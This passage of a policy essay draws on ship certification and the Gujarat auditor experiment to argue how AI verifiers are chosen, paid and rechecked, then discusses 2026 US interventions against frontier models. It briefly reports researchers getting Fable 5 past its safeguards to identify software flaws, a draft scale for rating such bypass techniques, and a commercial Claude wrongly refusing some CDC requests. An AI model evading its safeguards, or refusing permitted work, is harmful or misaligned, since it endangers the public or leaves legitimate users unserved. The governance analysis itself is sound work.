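American courts have been reluctant to make certifiers pay for disasters, partly because certifiers' fees are so small compared with the losses. In 1993 the same appeals court rejected a cruise line's $264 million claim against the American Bureau of Shipping, which had charged $85,000 for its work. The judges doubted that either side had meant the bureau to insure the ship for so much. Small AI verifiers would be even less able to pay damages than the developers they certify, so the threat of lawsuits would do little to keep them honest about the worst risks.

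### How the European Union responded

The European Union left shipowners free to choose and pay their societies but started to supervise the societies more closely. It tightened its rules in 2001, and in 2002 it created the European Maritime Safety Agency, whose staff inspect the societies' offices and visit ships. Under rules from 2009, the European Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its average turnover from the work the rules cover, or withdraw its recognition. The societies also had to set up and fund an independent body to check their quality systems.

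The rules made it harder for owners to shop for a lenient society. When a ship moves to a new society, the old one must hand over the ship's complete history, and the new one can't issue certificates until the owner has completed overdue repairs and inspections. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from dropping a verifier that found a problem and hiring another that knew nothing about it.

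Port inspectors provide another check on classification societies. European countries and Canada publish how often their inspectors detain ships because of faults each society was responsible for, so owners, insurers and flag states can compare the societies.

Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than two a year in the 2010s. But most of this fall came before the *Erika* sank. Governments in Europe and elsewhere also phased out single-hull tankers, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement came from better supervision of the certifiers.

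### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a checker comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator, which oversaw about 20,000 factories. Since 1996 the most polluting factories had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the regulator.

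The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for a false report. But factories often paid less for an audit than proper measurements would have cost, so some auditors were evidently making up their numbers. The average price was about $480, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800.

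The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
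- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more, from $700 for the worst quarter to $1,050 for the best half.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the study, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of these factories, without telling the auditors, to compare the audit reports with the true pollution levels.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. Under the new rules, this share fell to roughly 5%.

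Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution in the factories with the new rules. Most of the improvement came from changing the incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### What happened to pollution

The factories with honest audits also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. A standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

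The dirtiest factories made almost all of the cuts in pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, and that rise could have been due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. Accurate reports changed a factory's behavior only if it expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator seldom closed factories that were slightly over the limit, but it threatened most of those at more than ten times the limit with closure or loss of power.

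The average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, but the evidence that auditors reported more honestly is stronger than the evidence that factories polluted less.

### How far the result extends

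Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors started being paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. The researchers argue that rechecks alone would have been weak, since auditors could still have won business by being known for leniency. Random assignment alone would also have been weak if the fee didn't cover the cost of honest work.

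The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to bribe the people who rechecked them. It also did not test whether factories would pay into the pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

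Studies of other industries found similar results, although they weren't experiments. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them than when the brand did. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues found that garages in New York passed more cars on emissions tests when they had more competitors nearby. Competition among AI verifiers may therefore not make them better at finding danger if developers choose them.

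Random choice worked less well in a companion experiment in Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The same four researchers had the regulator double its inspections of some factories and choose the extra visits at random. Factories complied only slightly more, because the random visits found fewer of the worst polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. An AI regulator should probably assign evaluators at random but use its own judgment to decide which models to examine most closely.

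### Who chooses, pays and rechecks the checker

| | Who chose the checker | Who paid | Who rechecked the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | About 24 FAA engineers | The FAA misunderstood a critical system |
| *Erika* and *Prestige* | The shipowner | The shipowner | Flag states and port inspectors, unevenly | Certified tankers broke up |
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | Almost nobody | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
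| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | About 5% falsely within the limit |

In every failure in the table, the company being checked chose and paid the checker. That doesn't prove payment was the cause, since aircraft manufacturers had also paid the older designees. Those designees dealt directly with the FAA and expected to lose their position if they made bad decisions. Gujarat's auditors could in theory lose their licenses, but they had little reason to fear this because hardly anyone repeated their measurements.

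The Gujarat results support LawAI's objection to letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers. But assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common pool would not be enough. A verifier with a guaranteed fee could still be careless if nobody checked its work, so the government should also repeat some of the verification.

Rechecks would have to be more frequent for AI than they were in Gujarat, where each reading had a 20% chance of being rechecked. An auditor who falsified 10 readings there had only about an 11% chance of escaping every recheck. An AI evaluator might write only one major report a year, and at the same rate a false report would escape 80% of the time. A public agency should therefore repeat at least a few of the most important tests on every frontier model.

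AI evaluators may also need longer assignments than the yearly ones in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing, where the auditor needs time to learn how a client operates. An evaluator could stay with one developer for two or three years before the government moved it to another.

A second measurement of soot can show whether the first was honest, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous it is. The agency would have to examine how each team ran its tests before deciding that either was careless. Whoever does the testing should report worrying results directly to the agency, even when no rule specifically requires it, so that a developer's managers can't settle the matter among themselves, as Boeing's did.

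## Who may decide how much risk the public bears?

Honest, well-paid checkers can tell a government how dangerous a model is, but somebody still has to decide whether the danger is acceptable. In October 2026 Sam Altman explained how OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. He said that people should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and their own agency. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

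Altman is right that any limit short of a ban accepts some harm. Drug regulators, for example, approve medicines they know will kill a few patients. The dispute is over who should set the limit.

### The legitimacy argument

The case for a public decision starts from two premises:

1. Choosing how much danger other people should bear is a political decision, because it trades some people's safety for other people's benefits.
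2. A company that imposes a risk and profits from it may not make that choice alone.

Supporters conclude that an accountable public body should set the limit. Their conclusion needs a third premise, that only a public body can act for everyone exposed to the risk, including people who never use AI, because voters can replace the politicians responsible for that body. Without this premise, the argument could also support an industry board, which could stop a company from deciding alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already building such a board, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. Austin objects that no government agency oversees it.

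An international standard supports the first premise. Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and that society's current values determine what is tolerable. Under the safety frameworks, by contrast, each developer chooses which risks to track, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. Meta promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. A developer could therefore keep every promise in its framework and still expose people to more danger than they would accept.

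The second premise need not rule out the risks that companies routinely impose on strangers. A carmaker doesn't ask pedestrians before it sells a faster car, but it works within limits that public authorities set, such as crash standards and speed limits. American law sets no comparable limit on the catastrophic risk from a frontier model.

A better reply is that an elected president has already left this decision to developers. Trump's June executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and a White House official said in July that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This gives developers some democratic permission, but it doesn't define how much risk is too much, and Congress has passed no law that does.

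Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only who should decide. An elected government could legitimately accept more risk than the developers would have, and that decision could still be a mistake.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and 63% favored pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

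These results suggest that most Americans would reject Altman's trade, at least when a pollster describes it in general terms. They are weaker evidence about who Americans think should set the limit, because respondents who want "independent" standards might mean standards set by a federal agency, a private body or a panel of scientists. The question about a pause also combined AI with data centers, which some people oppose because of electricity bills.

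A poll of this kind also cannot show whether people would accept, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic in exchange for faster medical research. Making that choice requires studying the evidence, which is a good reason to give it to officials who answer to the public instead of settling it by poll.

### When officials intervened in 2026

A government that can stop a model could also use that power to help a favored company, punish a critic or take control of the technology. American officials intervened in frontier AI at least four times in 2026, and the record gives some support to these worries.

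| Target | Authority | Concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic as a military supplier (February and March) | Two laws on supply-chain security | Limits on military use, and trust in the company | One court struck down a designation; another upheld a parallel one |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Export-control law | A way around Fable's safeguards | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days |
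| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (June) | None; officials made a request | Strong hacking ability | Wide release on 9 July |
| Cryptography research at OpenAI and Anthropic (reported in December) | None; the NSA made a request | Newly discovered weaknesses | The companies restricted access but announced no pause |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to allow all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production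 Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them and had not given it a hearing before the designation.

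In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously Hegseth's warning that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

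The court's worry has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. But the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Stopping a contractor from using Claude in its civilian work did not make weapons more reliable.

The legitimacy argument limits what a company may do to others without public approval, but it doesn't oblige a company to take part in everything a government approves. It therefore doesn't count against Anthropic, a private company, for telling an elected government which military uses were acceptable. Declining to supply a product doesn't impose a risk on strangers in the way that releasing one does. The question would be harder if only one company could supply the technology.

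### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

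Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not give details of the danger. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks said the government acted as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

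Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. Fable had written code to exploit a flaw in one case, and Anthropic says every other model it tested, including at least eight older or weaker ones, could do the same. If so, the order removed very little danger. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but Commerce published no evidence at the time that would have let outsiders judge.

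The legal basis was doubtful too. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China but applied it to foreigners everywhere. It also casts doubt on whether answering a prompt counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the model. Rozenshtein found Commerce's legal authority at least plausible, but he notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

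Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government more access to future models before release. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The pressure led to a better safeguard, although the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A regulator with published criteria could have asked for the filter without first cutting off customers around the world.

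### Requests that are hard to refuse

On 25 June, 13 days after the Fable order, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The Information reported that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

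CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it widely on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The White House denied that it had approved anything, and an official says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted".

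OpenAI could formally have refused the request, but it had just seen the Commerce Department force a rival's best models off the market. A request made in those circumstances works much like a licensing rule, except that the company has no published standard to meet and no decision to appeal.

Officials probably issued the Fable order partly because they were worried about the models' abilities, since they soon pressured OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, as well. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. The pressure on OpenAI weakens that suspicion, although officials treated OpenAI more gently.

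In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. Because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, an outsider can't easily tell whether such a request protects the public or preserves a weakness the agency can use.

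Governments can also use their power to discourage caution. Austin reports that Trump threatened frontier AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development.

### Limits on the power to stop a model

Officials already intervene without a law designed for the purpose. A good law would define and limit their power to block models, although opponents of regulation can cite these cases as reasons not to grant that power.

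The first limit is on why the government may block a model. Amodei would allow it only for the four dangers in Anthropic's framework, so officials could not use such a law to punish a company for its views on surveillance.

The government would also need a way to measure those dangers. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique that worked on Fable would score low on what it adds to existing tools. Companies can help write the scale, but a public body should decide what score justifies a halt.

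Officials should also publish their reasons. They could keep technical details secret but state what danger they had found and why the order covered one model and not others. Under this rule, Commerce would have had to answer Anthropic's claim that older models could do the same thing. Other agencies might also have raised this question if they had reviewed the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress the order had no such review and didn't need one.

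Deadlines would keep an emergency measure from becoming permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. With a seven-day limit, Commerce would have had to convince that body by 19 June or let Fable return. A brief halt can reasonably require weaker evidence than a long one, because a week's delay costs a company only some revenue.

Courts can check officials, but Anthropic's experience suggests that they may be slow and may disagree. On 26 March, a California court temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations. Anthropic had challenged the other in an appeals court on 9 March, under a law that gives companies 60 days to seek review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In April, the appeals court refused to suspend that designation while it considered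 the case because it did not want to manage military purchasing during a war, according to MeriTalk. The court took more than six months to decide the case. A law on AI releases should set a short deadline for judges and let them examine classified evidence in private.

Making the regulator an independent agency adds little protection now that the president can dismiss its head at will. Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another.

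Splitting the decision between two bodies would help more. An agency could impose the short halt by itself, but would need an independent evaluator's finding of serious danger to extend it. The evaluator could not on its own stop a model. A president who controlled the agency could delay a disfavored company's model for a week, but not for a year. However, if the two bodies disagreed about a real danger, the model would go back on sale.

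### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues would put three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

1. Which person in the organisation can stop a decision, and who is accountable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders check that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What happens if AI systems build their successors too quickly for people to check them?

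An adequate answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested. "Our safety committee reviews every release" would be inadequate. A better answer from a developer would name the director who has had the power to halt any release since 1 March and report that she has used it twice.

For the third question, each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. If building took four months and checking took six, unanswered questions could accumulate with each new model. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the comparison only as a warning, because a long check can still be done badly.

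They would also place a supervisor inside each developer, financed by a common fund, with the authority to stop large training runs, risky releases and agents working outside a test environment. Anyone who overruled the supervisor would have to give reasons publicly. The supervisor would record decisions not to act, because a regulator can fail by never using its strongest powers. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its most severe power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

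The questions are just as useful for governments. The Commerce Secretary signed the Fable order, so the public knew whom to blame, but nobody outside his department had to agree to it. The White House denied that anyone in government had made a decision about GPT-5.6.

Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that naming people has a drawback, because someone who fears personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. A safety official might block a useful model for that reason. Their plan would also begin with voluntary publication and contracts, which an unwilling developer can avoid. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. But publishing who can stop a release takes little effort, and a developer can do it without waiting for its rivals.

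### People in other countries

The Fable order affected people around the world who can't vote in American elections. An American decision to allow a dangerous model would affect them too, but the two decisions aren't equally hard to justify.

A government may stop a company on its territory from endangering foreigners without their consent, much as it may stop a factory from poisoning a river that flows into the next country. But an American official who approves an AI model has no authority to accept a risk of an epidemic on behalf of Kenyans. Kenya could ban the model from its own market, but the ban would not keep out a virus that someone made with the model elsewhere.

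Stopping a model can also harm people abroad who need it for defense. On 26 June Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again to find flaws in their software. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its foreign partners. A government can reasonably serve its own citizens first when it must ration a tool, but it should quickly disclose any flaws that also put foreign hospitals and banks at risk.

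Google proposes that each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals, to avoid repeating the same tests in dozens of places. Thomas supports this for the long run. But most countries have no frontier developer, so they would mainly be accepting American and Chinese judgments about risks to their own people. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their rules in a coalition that other countries could join later, with each member keeping full authority over its own affairs. Countries outside the coalition would still share the risk but have no say in its rules.

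Until there is a wider agreement, a government that approves a model should give foreign deaths the same weight as domestic ones when it sets the limit on risk. It should also share its test results with other governments and consider their evidence before deciding. Foreign customers and investors have some influence because they can refuse to deal with a developer that won't say who has the power to stop it. That helps a large pension fund much more than a poor country with few customers.
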